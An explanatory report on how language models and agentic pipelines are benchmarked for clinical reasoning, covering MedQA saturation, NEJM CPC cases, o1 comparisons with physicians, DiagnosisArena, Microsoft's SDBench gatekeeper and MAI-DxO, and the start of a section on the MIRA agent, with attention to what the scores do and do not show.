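# Medical decision-making benchmarks for language models, and whether multi-step agentic pipelines improve clinical reasoning

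## What clinical reasoning is and how language models came to be tested on it

Clinical reasoning is the thinking that takes a doctor or nurse from a patient's complaint to a decision about care. It includes naming the disease, deciding what to ask and which tests to order, and choosing what to do while the answer is still uncertain. Since about 2022, researchers have tested large language models (the AI systems behind tools like ChatGPT) on this work, at first with questions from medical licensing exams and later with long, difficult cases. Many developers now wrap a model in software that calls it several times, sometimes with each call playing a different specialist, and report that the wrapped version diagnoses better than the model alone. Whether the wrapping caused the improvement is a separate question from whether a higher score would mean better care, but the two are easy to confuse.

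### The parts of clinical reasoning

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man tells his family doctor that he has felt tired for five weeks, sweats at night and has lost some weight. Dozens of conditions could cause these symptoms, so the doctor starts by gathering findings. She asks about travel, cough, medication and recent dental work, and learns that a dentist pulled one of his teeth two months ago. He hadn't mentioned it because he saw no connection. She also finds a mild fever and a heart murmur that nobody has noted before.

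She can now form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. She puts infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining and usually of a valve, at the top because of the fever and the new murmur. Lymphoma and tuberculosis stay on the list because either could cause sweats and weight loss. Based on this ranking, she takes several blood cultures before anyone gives him an antibiotic, since the drug could stop bacteria from growing in the laboratory, and requests an ultrasound scan of his heart. She does not order a bone marrow biopsy on the first day because it would hurt, cost money and probably provide little useful information.

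Then she has to decide when to stop testing. If the cultures all grow the same streptococcus and the scan shows a clump of infected material on a valve, tests for lymphoma would hardly change her mind. If the scan shows nothing, stopping would be a mistake, because an ultrasound through the chest wall misses some infected valves and a probe passed down the esophagus gives a better view.

Deciding how to care for him is a separate task from diagnosis, which researchers call management reasoning. He needs a hospital bed, weeks of intravenous antibiotics, a check for penicillin allergy, a surgeon's opinion in case the valve fails, and follow-up. Some of this can't wait for the diagnosis. If he had arrived in shock, she would have started antibiotics as soon as she had taken the cultures, while lymphoma and tuberculosis were still possible diagnoses.

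### Models, pipelines and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. In medicine, the system may be a language model on its own or a larger piece of software that calls one. The base model is the language model itself, without the surrounding software.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. In 2022 users had to ask for those steps in the prompt. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) points out that current models produce them unasked because developers now train them to. Other models are designed to answer without intermediate steps. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (Yang, Vrettos and colleagues, 2026) tested four that write no text and return a probability for each answer option in a single pass, in under half a second.

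An agentic pipeline is software that calls one or more models several times, with assigned roles, tools or checks, before it gives an answer. An early example is MedAgents, which a Yale team introduced in 2023. ICT&health's *Benchmark compares new AI reasoning for clinical decisions* (2026) describes how its models take the roles of surgeon, radiologist or pathologist and debate possible answers over several rounds until they agree. For the man with the murmur, a pipeline might use one call to list diagnoses, another to argue against the most likely one and a third to pick the next test, all with the same base model. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes the model, which supplies language and knowledge, from the agentic system, which organizes them into a workflow with planning, memory, outside tools and revision.

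The distinction between models and pipelines has become less clear since 2023, when a pipeline had to supply step-by-step reasoning from outside the model. A base model of late 2026 may already do much of that reasoning before it begins its answer, which leaves the pipeline less to add.

### Why exam questions stopped separating models

For several years the standard test was MedQA, a public set of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The test set has 1,273 questions, each with four answer options. A MedQA-style question about the invented patient would give his age, the sweats, the pulled tooth, the murmur and the culture result, and then offer four diagnoses. The question writer would already have gathered the findings, chosen the tests and narrowed the differential to four.

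Scores rose quickly between 2022 and 2024. In 2022 the best model with special medical training scored 50.3%, and OpenAI's Codex scored 60.2%, just over the human pass mark of 60%. GPT-4 reached 86.1% in 2023, close to the human expert score of 87% given by Nananukul and Kejriwal. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in late 2024, set a record of 96.0%, according to *Science and Medicine*, a chapter of the yearly AI survey from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

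After that, scores leveled off. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a leaderboard from an independent testing company, still ranked o1 first in April 2026 with 96.52%, ahead of GPT 5.1 at 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 96.37%. The top thirteen models were within 1.4 points of one another. Vals AI's baseline test used 2,000 questions, so chance alone can move a score near 96% by almost a point in either direction. The company has since stopped running the test on new models.

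So that table doesn't include the newest flagships, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The best late-2026 figures come from Nananukul and Kejriwal, who tested fourteen models in September. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied at 94.7%, and two DeepSeek models scored slightly lower, with overlapping confidence intervals. The strongest models of late 2026 probably score in the mid-90s on licensing questions, above the expert figure, but the test can't establish their order. Twelve of the fourteen models were included in an analysis of question difficulty. All twelve, including a small model that scored only 67.5% overall, correctly answered the same 52% of the MedQA questions, so those questions can no longer be used to determine which model is better.

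MedQA scores also have little room left to rise, partly because some of the questions appear to be flawed. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), at least three US physicians re-answered every MedQA test question. They found that 3.8% lacked needed information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had the wrong answer marked as correct, and 0.7% allowed more than one answer. If those groups barely overlap, physicians consider about 7% of the questions flawed, so a model that scores 96% must match the official key on some of them. It could sometimes do so through sound inference, but also through luck or having seen the question in training.

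Models have not saturated every benchmark. On MedMCQA, a set from Indian medical entrance exams, the best model in the September runs scored 83.8%, compared with 90% for experts. On PubMedQA, where the task is to answer a research question from a study's abstract, the best score was 81.6%, hardly above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. Errors in the answer keys may explain some of the shortfall. Of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, 90 came from these two sets, and on most of the 107 at least eight models chose the same answer that the key marked wrong. But no clinician has judged which answers are right, and models trained on overlapping web text can make the same mistake. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of only about 24% on MedXpertQA, a much harder question set, though many of the 61 models tested were small.

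A bigger worry than the missing headroom is that the multiple-choice format itself raises scores. When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the answer options on three exam-style sets and had another model grade the free-text answers, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop is probably unfair to the models, since a question that ends "which of the following is true" may have no single answer without the options. But every model fell by at least 24 points, and awkward wording seems unlikely to explain all of that. Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, reached a similar view after altering the structure of Polish exam questions. They found little evidence that models had seen the questions before, but still concluded that standard multiple-choice scores are an unreliable guide to competence.

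The best single-pass model scored 0.99 on MedQA on a measure of how well its probabilities separate right options from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On emergency triage, which requires weighing several findings to assign a level of urgency, the best of the four models was right 56% of the time, compared with 85% for triage nurses. A slower reasoning model might well do better at triage; Yang and colleagues found that text-writing models from the same families scored three to five points higher across 32 mixed tasks. Still, the MedQA result suggests that a system can do very well on licensing questions without any written working, which makes them a poor test of clinical reasoning.

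### The move to long, hard cases

Researchers wanted tests that left models more room to improve, so they turned to the hard cases that medical journals publish as puzzles for experts, especially the clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model reads a long report and must produce its own list of diagnoses rather than choose from given options. In 2024, the Gemini-based model that scored 91.1% on MedQA ranked the right diagnosis first in only 30.7% of these cases and included it in a list of ten in 72.3%.

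Those figures are also out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarizes an evaluation in which o1-preview, an early version of o1, ranked the right diagnosis first in 52% of 143 such cases. In the same evaluation, the model's median score for management reasoning was 86%, compared with 34% for physicians using their conventional resources, though this comparison rests on only five cases. Even so, the AI Index concludes that language models have surpassed most existing tests of clinical reasoning, so hard cases may be becoming too easy to be a useful test, as the licensing exam did.

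A long case also leaves much of what the family doctor did untested, because the report already contains the question about the tooth and its answer. Some researchers therefore now build simulated encounters in which the model has to obtain the findings itself. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 333 such encounters, written by clinicians, and scores the parts of each separately. Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of them, but it also raised every topic and completed every clinical action that the case's author required in only 29.4%. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 87.4% and 24.3%. The all-or-nothing rule is strict, and another clinician might have required different steps, but a gap of more than sixty points, which a score for diagnosis alone would have hidden, is hard to attribute to such differences in judgment.

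### Three claims between a score and a patient

Arguments for using these systems usually rest on three claims, and the AI Index has material on all of them. It reports that Microsoft's pipeline, the AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, solved 85.5% of a set of difficult journal cases with OpenAI's o3 as its base model, while 21 practicing physicians working without their usual tools solved about 20%. It also reports that systems of several cooperating agents have beaten single-agent baselines by 7% to over 60%. It describes the effect of AI-assisted reasoning on patients' outcomes as an open question that needs prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the moment of care.

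A high score on such cases is claimed to show that a system reasons well about patients. Whether it does depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which the test measures the ability it is said to measure. That in turn depends on how the cases were turned into test items, how much the system had to find out for itself, who graded the answers, and whether the cases were in the model's training data.

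Comparing the pipeline's 85% with the doctors' 20% doesn't show whether the added software raised the score. That requires running the same base model, o3, on the same cases without the pipeline. The reported gains of 7% to over 60% do come from comparisons with single agents, but that range combines different tasks and systems, and a large gain over a weak or old model is little evidence of how much the same pipeline would add to a strong one.

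The claim about patients is that the system is fit for use in care. A headline accuracy figure answers none of the questions a health system would have to ask first, and most of the research does not address them. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) makes this argument about exam scores. Fan and colleagues mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that they relied mainly on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert reviews. Yang and colleagues cite a separate review of 519 studies of language models in health care, of which 44.5% tested medical knowledge and 5% used data from real patient care.

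One of these claims can be true while another is false. A pipeline might be useful but no better than its base model, in which case a hospital would only be paying more than it needs to. Or it might score twenty points higher than its base model on journal cases and still be dangerous on a ward, if the cases it gets wrong are like that of the man with the infected valve, where a missed diagnosis can kill.

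## How published hard cases become test questions

A CPC case begins as a meeting at Massachusetts General Hospital. An expert who usually had no part in the patient's care works from a written account of a real case to a diagnosis in front of an audience. The *New England Journal of Medicine* later prints the account, the expert's reasoning and the confirmed diagnosis. The series began in 1923, and Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases*, gathered all 7,102 cases published by February 2025. To turn a case into a test question, benchmark designers must choose which parts of the printed text the model will see and what counts as a correct answer, and these choices can change the model's score by tens of points.

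### From a printed case to a test item

The printed cases follow a standard order. A section headed "Presentation of Case" contains the history, the examination and the early test results. "Differential Diagnosis" contains the expert's reasoning, and the deciding test, often a biopsy, and the final diagnosis follow. Buckley and colleagues used this material to build CPC-Bench, a benchmark with ten kinds of task. For the main task, they give the model the full text of the first section and nothing after it. They use only cases with a "Differential Diagnosis" section, which leaves 377 of the 409 published between January 2015 and February 2025. They also leave out the figures, but the model still gets some of their content because the text often reports what a scan showed.

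The reference diagnosis comes from the last section of the published case that contains the word "diagnosis". This rule should select the confirmed answer rather than the expert's opinion, which can be wrong. The tested model returns a ranked list of ten diagnoses in its own words, and a model judge checks whether the reference diagnosis is on the list and how high it ranks.

It is much easier to include the right diagnosis in a list than to give it as a single answer. In Case 36-2021, the patient had an infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) prints the list from OpenAI's o1-preview, which ranked anthrax of the skin first, tularemia second and the correct infection third. Two doctors gave this answer five points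 out of five, because their scale awards full marks if the exact diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. A doctor who acted only on the first diagnosis would wrongly report anthrax to the health authorities, and a top-1 score would count the same answer as a failure.

### GPT-4 and Google's diagnosis model

In 2023 Zahir Kanjee, Byron Crowe and Adam Rodman, doctors at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, tested GPT-4 on 70 CPC cases from 2021 and 2022. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), which reused the same cases, reports that GPT-4's list of possible diagnoses contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 72.9% of them.

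Daniel McDuff and colleagues at Google fine-tuned PaLM 2, one of the company's earlier language models, to produce differential diagnoses and compared it with 20 internal medicine physicians on 302 CPC cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) includes a table of the results from their 2025 paper in *Nature*. The physicians listed the right diagnosis among their first ten in 44.4% of cases on their own and 51.7% with the model's help. The model alone did so in 59.1%.

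The doctors working "on their own" could still search the internet freely, yet they ranked the right diagnosis first only 24% of the time. They were general internists, and a journal had picked the cases from across medicine for their difficulty. Their score reflects how hard CPC cases are for a generalist and is a poor measure of how often doctors misdiagnose their own patients. Later studies have reused the 24% figure many times. Buckley and colleagues compared it with the results of OpenAI's o3, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of their 377 cases and in its top ten in 84%, although the doctors had answered a different set of cases.

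### Six experiments with o1

The fullest comparison with physicians so far appeared in *Science* on April 30, 2026. Brodeur and colleagues ran six experiments, five with o1-preview and the last with the finished o1. For most of them, they reused cases that doctors and GPT-4 had answered in an earlier study, so they only had to collect and grade the new model's answers.

| Experiment | Cases | o1-preview or o1 | Comparison |
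|---|---|---|---|
| CPC diagnosis | 143 | Right diagnosis listed in 78.3%, ranked first in 52% | On 70 shared cases, exact or very close in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4 |
| Written reasoning on virtual patients | 20, at four stages each | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | GPT-4 47 of 80; attending physicians 28 of 80; residents 16 of 72 |
| Management | 5 | Median 89% | GPT-4 42%; physicians with GPT-4 41%; physicians with usual resources 34% |
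| Older diagnostic cases, never released | 6 | Median 97% | GPT-4 92%; physicians with GPT-4 76%; physicians with usual resources 74% |
| Estimating probabilities | 5 | Modestly better than GPT-4 overall | 553 practitioners, whose estimates varied far more |
| Emergency second opinions | 76, at three points each | 67.1% exact or very close at triage | Two attending physicians, 55.3% and 50.0% |

On the 143 CPC cases, o1-preview's accuracy depends on what counts as correct. It was 52% if only the first diagnosis counts (95% confidence interval 44% to 61%), 78.3% if the right diagnosis may be anywhere on the list, and 97.9% if a merely helpful suggestion also counts. On 101 cases that the doctors in McDuff's study had also answered, o1-preview beat them on both top-1 and top-10 accuracy, and this comparison is sounder than one between different sets of cases.

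The researchers also asked o1-preview which tests it would order next. Two physicians judged the plan correct in 87.5% of 136 cases and unhelpful in only 1.5%, but their scale didn't penalize ordering too many tests. In one case, the hospital's first step was a CT scan of the bowel for suspected Crohn's disease. The model's plan listed 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy "if indicated", and the graders still rated it helpful. In another case, it proposed 20 tests but missed the important one, a blood ammonia level. CPC-Bench has the same weakness because it gives full marks to any plan that includes the tests the hospital ran, so o3's 98% on that task is weak evidence that it would order tests sensibly. Under this scoring, the family doctor who held off on the biopsy for the man with the heart murmur would get no credit for doing so.

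The virtual patients came from NEJM Healer, a teaching program that reveals each case in four stages. The ten-point scale measures how well someone documents their reasoning, so the doctors' low scores may partly reflect how briefly doctors write. A second measure, which seems more directly related to safety, is the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses (dangerous ones a doctor must consider) included in the first list of possible diagnoses. The median for o1-preview was 0.92, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

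The median score in the management experiment was 86% in the preprint, the figure the AI Index quotes, and 89% in the final version, for which the researchers collected three answers to each case. The physicians' scores come from a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 doctors answered the five cases between November 2023 and April 2024.

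In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the Substack writer allenlimd argues that the 55-point gap between the model and physicians with their usual resources is not clear evidence that the model is better. This seems partly right, because a rubric that awards points for each appropriate step favors whoever writes down the most steps, and a doctor answering a study question may leave out what seems obvious. But GPT-4 also writes long answers and scored only 42%, so length is unlikely to explain the whole difference. It's hard to tell from five cases how much of the difference length explains.

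o1-preview's advantage over doctors was less certain in the two remaining vignette experiments. On the six older diagnostic cases, it scored an estimated 20.2 points above physicians with their usual resources, but the interval runs from 0.4 points below them to 40.9 above. The preprint reports the probability estimates as medians for each disease. For a low-risk patient with a positive stress test, the true chance of coronary disease was between 2% and 11%. The model's median estimate was 10.9%, and the clinicians' was 70%. For a urinary tract infection after a positive test, the reference range was 0% to 8.3%, and o1-preview's median estimate was 90%, further off than the clinicians' 80%.

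The abstract's claim that the model "outperformed physician baselines" in all experiments is too strong for these results. The preprint's title went further and called the model's performance superhuman, but the published title omits that word.

### The emergency patients

The sixth experiment deserves the most attention because nobody had written up its cases as puzzles. The researchers randomly selected patients from a two-week period at Beth Israel Deaconess who had come to the emergency room and then been admitted to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit. Seventy-six remained in the final analysis. For each patient, the researchers cut off the electronic record at three points: nurse triage, evaluation by the emergency doctor, and admission.

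Two internists read each patient's whole record, including later visits, and decided on the final diagnosis. Two other internists, GPT-4o and o1 then saw only the record up to each cutoff and listed up to five diagnoses. Software converted every answer to a plain ranked list with abbreviations spelled out, to hide who had written it. The first pair of internists graded the lists and, when asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, answered "can't tell" 84% and 94% of the time.

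| Point in the record | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1's result was 51 of 76 patients, against 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By the time of admission, its lead over the better doctor had shrunk to two patients, and the study found significant differences only at the first two stages. With so few patients, the margin of error on o1's 67.1% at triage is about ten percentage points either way. Grading added some noise too, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before discussing their differences.

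According to the preprint, the triage data also included a presumptive diagnosis, and the records from later stages included the treating doctors' assessments. The model and the two physicians all had this help, so the comparison between them is fair. But the model's 81.6% accuracy at admission doesn't measure how well it would diagnose without that help.

Everyone in the sample was ill enough for admission, so the experiment can't show how often o1 would suggest a frightening disease in someone who could safely go home. The two physicians were internists giving a second opinion on paper, whereas an emergency doctor's first job is to decide who needs treatment now and who needs a bed. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge this and call the experiment a proof of concept. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the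 University of Sheffield raises perhaps the most useful objection, that nobody has analyzed which patients the model got wrong. If its 25 misses at triage were mostly elderly people or people who spoke little English, you couldn't tell from the average.

Still, this is better evidence than another CPC score because the patients were close enough to a consecutive series to be ordinary cases, the notes were as untidy as real notes, and the graders didn't know whose answer they were reading.

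### DiagnosisArena and selection for difficulty

CPC-Bench takes every diagnostic case from one journal over a decade. *DiagnosisArena* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on ten journals but keeps only cases that other models failed to diagnose. The team started with 4,175 case reports, removed sections on treatment and outcome, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the remaining text into case information, physical examination, diagnostic tests and final diagnosis. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Baichuan-M1 then tried each case twice, and the team removed any case that at least one model got right even once.

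Other models then checked that each remaining case contained enough information to reach the answer, and the team dropped cases on which DeepSeek-R1, in eight attempts, never reached a diagnosis even related to the correct one. Board-certified physicians reviewed the rest and removed cases with missing information or an ambiguous answer, which left 1,113 items. The model being tested lists five diagnoses for each item, and a judge model gives credit only if one is identical to the reference diagnosis.

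The best model in 2025, o3, scored 51.12%, while o1 scored 31.09% and DeepSeek-R1 17.79%. These scores alone don't establish the substantial gap that Zhu and colleagues see between the models' performance and professional competence. No doctors took the test, and the filter removed nearly everything that the models of the time found easy, so any similar model was bound to do badly. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were at a particular disadvantage because they had already failed every case in the set twice.

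One published item suggests that models may also score low because they don't see the images. A man in his mid-60s has palpitations, and ultrasound shows a thin, highly mobile strand just below the aortic valve. The reference diagnosis is accessory mitral valve tissue, an extra piece of valve present from birth. Of the eight models whose answers Zhu and colleagues print, only o3-mini got it right. Four of the others put a papillary fibroelastoma, a small benign tumor, first. The researchers attribute the errors to a tendency to default to common diseases, but this tumor is rare too, and the case text reports that the scans showed no definite attachment to either valve. The journal's readers could watch the moving images, but the models had only the captions, from which a fibroelastoma seems a reasonable first guess.

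### Scores for newer models

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the other newest flagship models on CPC cases, CPC-Bench or DiagnosisArena. The most recent DiagnosisArena scores come from the company John Snow Labs, which used other firms' models as baselines for its own pipeline. The margins reported in *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 50.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 51.0% on 915 of the cases.

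That is the level o3 reached in 2025. Progress on hard cases may have stalled, but the two tests used different subsets and probably different prompts, and a vendor has little reason to get the best results from its competitors' models. Some of the remaining items may also be unanswerable from text, like the strand below the valve. An inexpensive rerun of o3 and a late-2026 model under identical conditions would settle much of this.

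The 2026 revision of Buckley and colleagues' study includes a newer model, GPT-5.4, inside the team's own pipeline, Dr. CaBot. The team gave the pipeline summary letters about 72 patients whose doctors had asked a national research network for help with an undiagnosed illness. The pipeline named the specific disease or gene in 13 of the 26 cases (50%) where the network had evaluated the patient and found a diagnosis. It agreed with the network in 33 of the 46 cases (72%) where the network had only suggested a diagnosis from the records. The two groups of patients may differ in difficulty, but it is also easier to match a diagnosis suggested from similar records than one established by evaluating the patient.

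For the newest flagship models, the closest substitute is Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which tests a different skill, recognizing dangerous cases without raising the alarm over harmless ones. A model loses seven points for missing a serious case completely and one point for a needless escalation. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest score, 73.5, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Fable 5.1 and even the older Gemini 3.1 Pro is within the margin of error.

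### What happens when the case file shrinks

CPC-Bench also has tasks that withhold information, which show how much a CPC score depends on what is in the case file. Doctors divided 20 cases each into events, such as "at home, six months earlier" or "admission to another hospital", and a model trained on their annotations divided the remaining cases. The average case had about eight events. After only the first event, o3 included the right diagnosis in its list 27% of the time. After the fifth, that figure was 29 points higher, and with the whole presentation it reached 84%.

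GPT-4o started at 24%, about the same as o3, but gained only 15 points over the same stretch. o3's advantage therefore lay mostly in using findings that someone had already collected. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in 21 models tested on 29 standardized cases. The models were weakest at drawing up a differential diagnosis and stronger at naming the final diagnosis and at management.

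Another task removes the normal results, such as a note that the lymph nodes were not swollen. These results are in the file only because a clinician thought to check. Without them, top-1 accuracy dropped by four or five points on average. That is less than one might expect, which suggests that the diagnoses in these cases depend mostly on the abnormal findings.

Removing the text lowers accuracy far more. Given only a case's images and tables, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 19% of 356 cases, compared with 60% from the text. On the journal's separate five-option picture quizzes, it scored 82% overall, 67% on questions without a case description, and 55% on radiology questions without one. When a model seems to diagnose a CPC case from a scan, it is mostly relying on the radiologist's description of that scan.

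Even the shortened files give the model each finding in the order the hospital obtained it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* removes that help by turning 304 of the journal's cases into encounters in which the system has to ask for findings.

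## Simulated consultations in which findings must be requested

Microsoft's researchers built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from consecutive cases that the journal printed between 2017 and 2025. The system first sees two or three sentences about the patient. It must request everything else from a gatekeeper, a model that has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked. Unlike a finished case report, this format tests whether the system can choose what to find out and recognize when it has enough evidence to stop.

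### What the gatekeeper reveals

At each turn, the system can ask questions about the patient's history or examination, order specific tests, or give a diagnosis. It can give only one diagnosis, which ends the encounter. A model judge then compares the answer with the published diagnosis, and another program estimates what the workup would have cost.

If the man with the infected heart valve were an SDBench case, the opening might mention only his age, tiredness and night sweats. A system that asked about recent dental work would learn about the pulled tooth. If it ordered "blood work", the gatekeeper would reject the request as too vague, and the system would have to order blood cultures by name. The gatekeeper would then report which bacteria grew, but not that they suggest endocarditis, because its physician-devised rules forbid interpretation and hints. It also withholds scans until the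 system orders them, and it reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis by itself only if the system orders the exact test that shows it.

In early trials, doctors and models often asked for details that the published case didn't include. The gatekeeper at first answered "Not Available", which gave clues away. A case report mostly contains tests that the hospital's doctors had a reason to run, so a missing result suggests that the suspicion behind the request was wrong. A system that ordered a tuberculosis test for the man with the murmur and got "Not Available" could drop tuberculosis from its list without evidence against it. The reply also discouraged reasonable diagnostic routes that the hospital happened not to take.

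The researchers therefore had the gatekeeper invent a result that fits the rest of the case, and nothing in the reply shows that it is invented. A panel of physicians checked 508 replies, some with real results and some with invented ones, for leaked clues, results of tests nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive findings that came too early. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, they flagged eight replies and, after discussing them, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

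This is good evidence that the gatekeeper rarely reveals the answer outright, but weaker evidence about the results it invents. The gatekeeper can see the final diagnosis when it invents a value, and a plausible normal result would pass the reviewers' checks even if it steered the system toward the answer.

### A few turns of one case

The preprint includes a transcript of Microsoft's pipeline, MAI-DxO, working on a case on June 26, 2025, the day the journal published the case. The patient is a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The opening description also mentions thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the middle of her chest, and around her heart and blood vessels. Her first doctor could not have known about the thickening without a scan, so the pipeline started with more information than a doctor usually has.

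It first asked five questions. The answers showed that she had been getting more breathless for two months, needed three pillows to sleep, and was very thirsty and passing a lot of urine. Eight days earlier, she had started taking desmopressin, which replaces a hormone that limits urine. Five more questions, about her joints, home, habits and family, did little to narrow the list.

In the third round, the pipeline asked why she was taking desmopressin. The gatekeeper replied that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a lack of the hormone that desmopressin replaces. The pipeline also asked about earlier scans and received reports of thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta. It had now asked fifteen questions and ordered no tests.

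At this point, the pipeline's leading diagnosis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes tumor-like masses. Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare cancer in which abnormal immune cells invade many organs, was second, and lymphoma was third. The pipeline ordered some inexpensive general blood tests and a test to measure IgG4, the antibody that gives the first disease its name. The IgG4 level was normal, at 62 mg per deciliter, and two markers of inflammation were high. The pipeline then moved Erdheim-Chester disease to first and IgG4-related disease to third, and ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation common in Erdheim-Chester disease.

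Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. If the pipeline had stopped after its fifteen questions, it would have diagnosed IgG4-related disease, and the transcript would show that it never ordered the blood test that later changed its ranking. When a model receives the whole case at once, an evaluator can't see whether it would have stopped too soon.

The transcript also illustrates the problem with invented results. Microsoft's researchers labeled each reply as real or synthetic for readers but didn't give the pipeline the labels. The normal IgG4 level was synthetic. The gatekeeper, which had access to the correct diagnosis, made it up, and that result moved the leading diagnosis down to third place. A normal level wouldn't rule that disease out, since some patients with it have normal levels. The reply about diabetes insipidus, which is common in Erdheim-Chester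 disease, was also labeled synthetic, although the patient's thirst and heavy urination came from the published case.

Another case shows how this format can reveal needless testing. A patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Without the pipeline, OpenAI's o3 suspected antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis after $3,431 of care. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A test for toxic alcohols supported the diagnosis, and the total was $795. The researchers chose this case to illustrate their pipeline's strengths, so it is weak evidence of how often such a difference occurs.

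### What the cost estimate measures

SDBench charges $300 for a doctor's visit. All the questions that a system asks before its next test order count as one visit, so the fifteen questions to the woman with the swelling cost $300 in total. A language model translates each test order into standard US billing codes, which the researchers match to a large American health system's 2023 price list. This worked for over 98% of orders, and a language model estimated the remaining prices.

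The test-planning tasks in CPC-Bench and the o1 experiments don't measure cost, so a system could order any number of tests without penalty. On SDBench, o3 alone spent an average of $7,850 per case, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. Lower spending isn't necessarily better, though. The weaker models spent less partly because they considered fewer diseases, so they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

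The cost estimate also depends on how many requests a system can make at once. MAI-DxO could ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at a time, while the physicians worked through a chat window one request at a time. When the researchers limited the pipeline to one request at a time on the 56 newest cases, its accuracy didn't change, but its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991, presumably because some early results made later tests unnecessary. Cost comparisons with the physicians are therefore somewhat unfair to the pipeline.

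Price is a crude measure of a test's drawbacks because it leaves out risk, discomfort and delay, as the researchers acknowledge. More seriously, SDBench gives no credit for confirming a diagnosis.

For the man with the murmur, a system that answered "bacterial endocarditis" as soon as it was given the details about the murmur and the tooth would probably get the diagnosis right for $300, an almost perfect result. On a ward, his doctors would still need the blood cultures to choose an antibiotic. The two scores don't show whether a correct answer was well supported or a lucky early guess.

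### Ordinary emergency cases

The original SDBench includes only patients with diseases notable enough to publish. None is healthy or has a harmless complaint, so the preprint couldn't measure false alarms, and it was unknown whether its results would carry over to everyday illness. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reported that a revised study appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The revised study adds a set of more typical emergency department cases.

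These cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of emergency records, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports 80% accuracy for MAI-DxO on them, compared with 47% for physicians. The pipeline's advantage is therefore not limited to rare diseases. But an emergency record usually contains far fewer results than a CPC case, so the gatekeeper probably has to invent more of the findings it gives the system.

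### MIRA and the simulated hospital record

A system called MIRA works inside a simulated electronic health record, where it can diagnose and treat patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 574 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymized records from Beth Israel Deaconess. The same Boston hospital supplied the patients for the o1 experiment. Each of MIRA's patients had one of eight conditions, most commonly appendicitis (148 patients) or gallbladder inflammation (129), and least commonly pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23).

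A second model plays the patient and answers only from the history in the chart. MIRA does everything else through eleven tools. It can request a physical examination, blood and urine tests, microbiology and imaging, and it can plan its next steps, prescribe drugs, search for and schedule procedures, and admit the patient. For pancreatic cancer, it can also look up earlier results. The researchers count more than 85,000 options, but over 80,000 are procedure codes. MIRA can choose from 246 blood tests.

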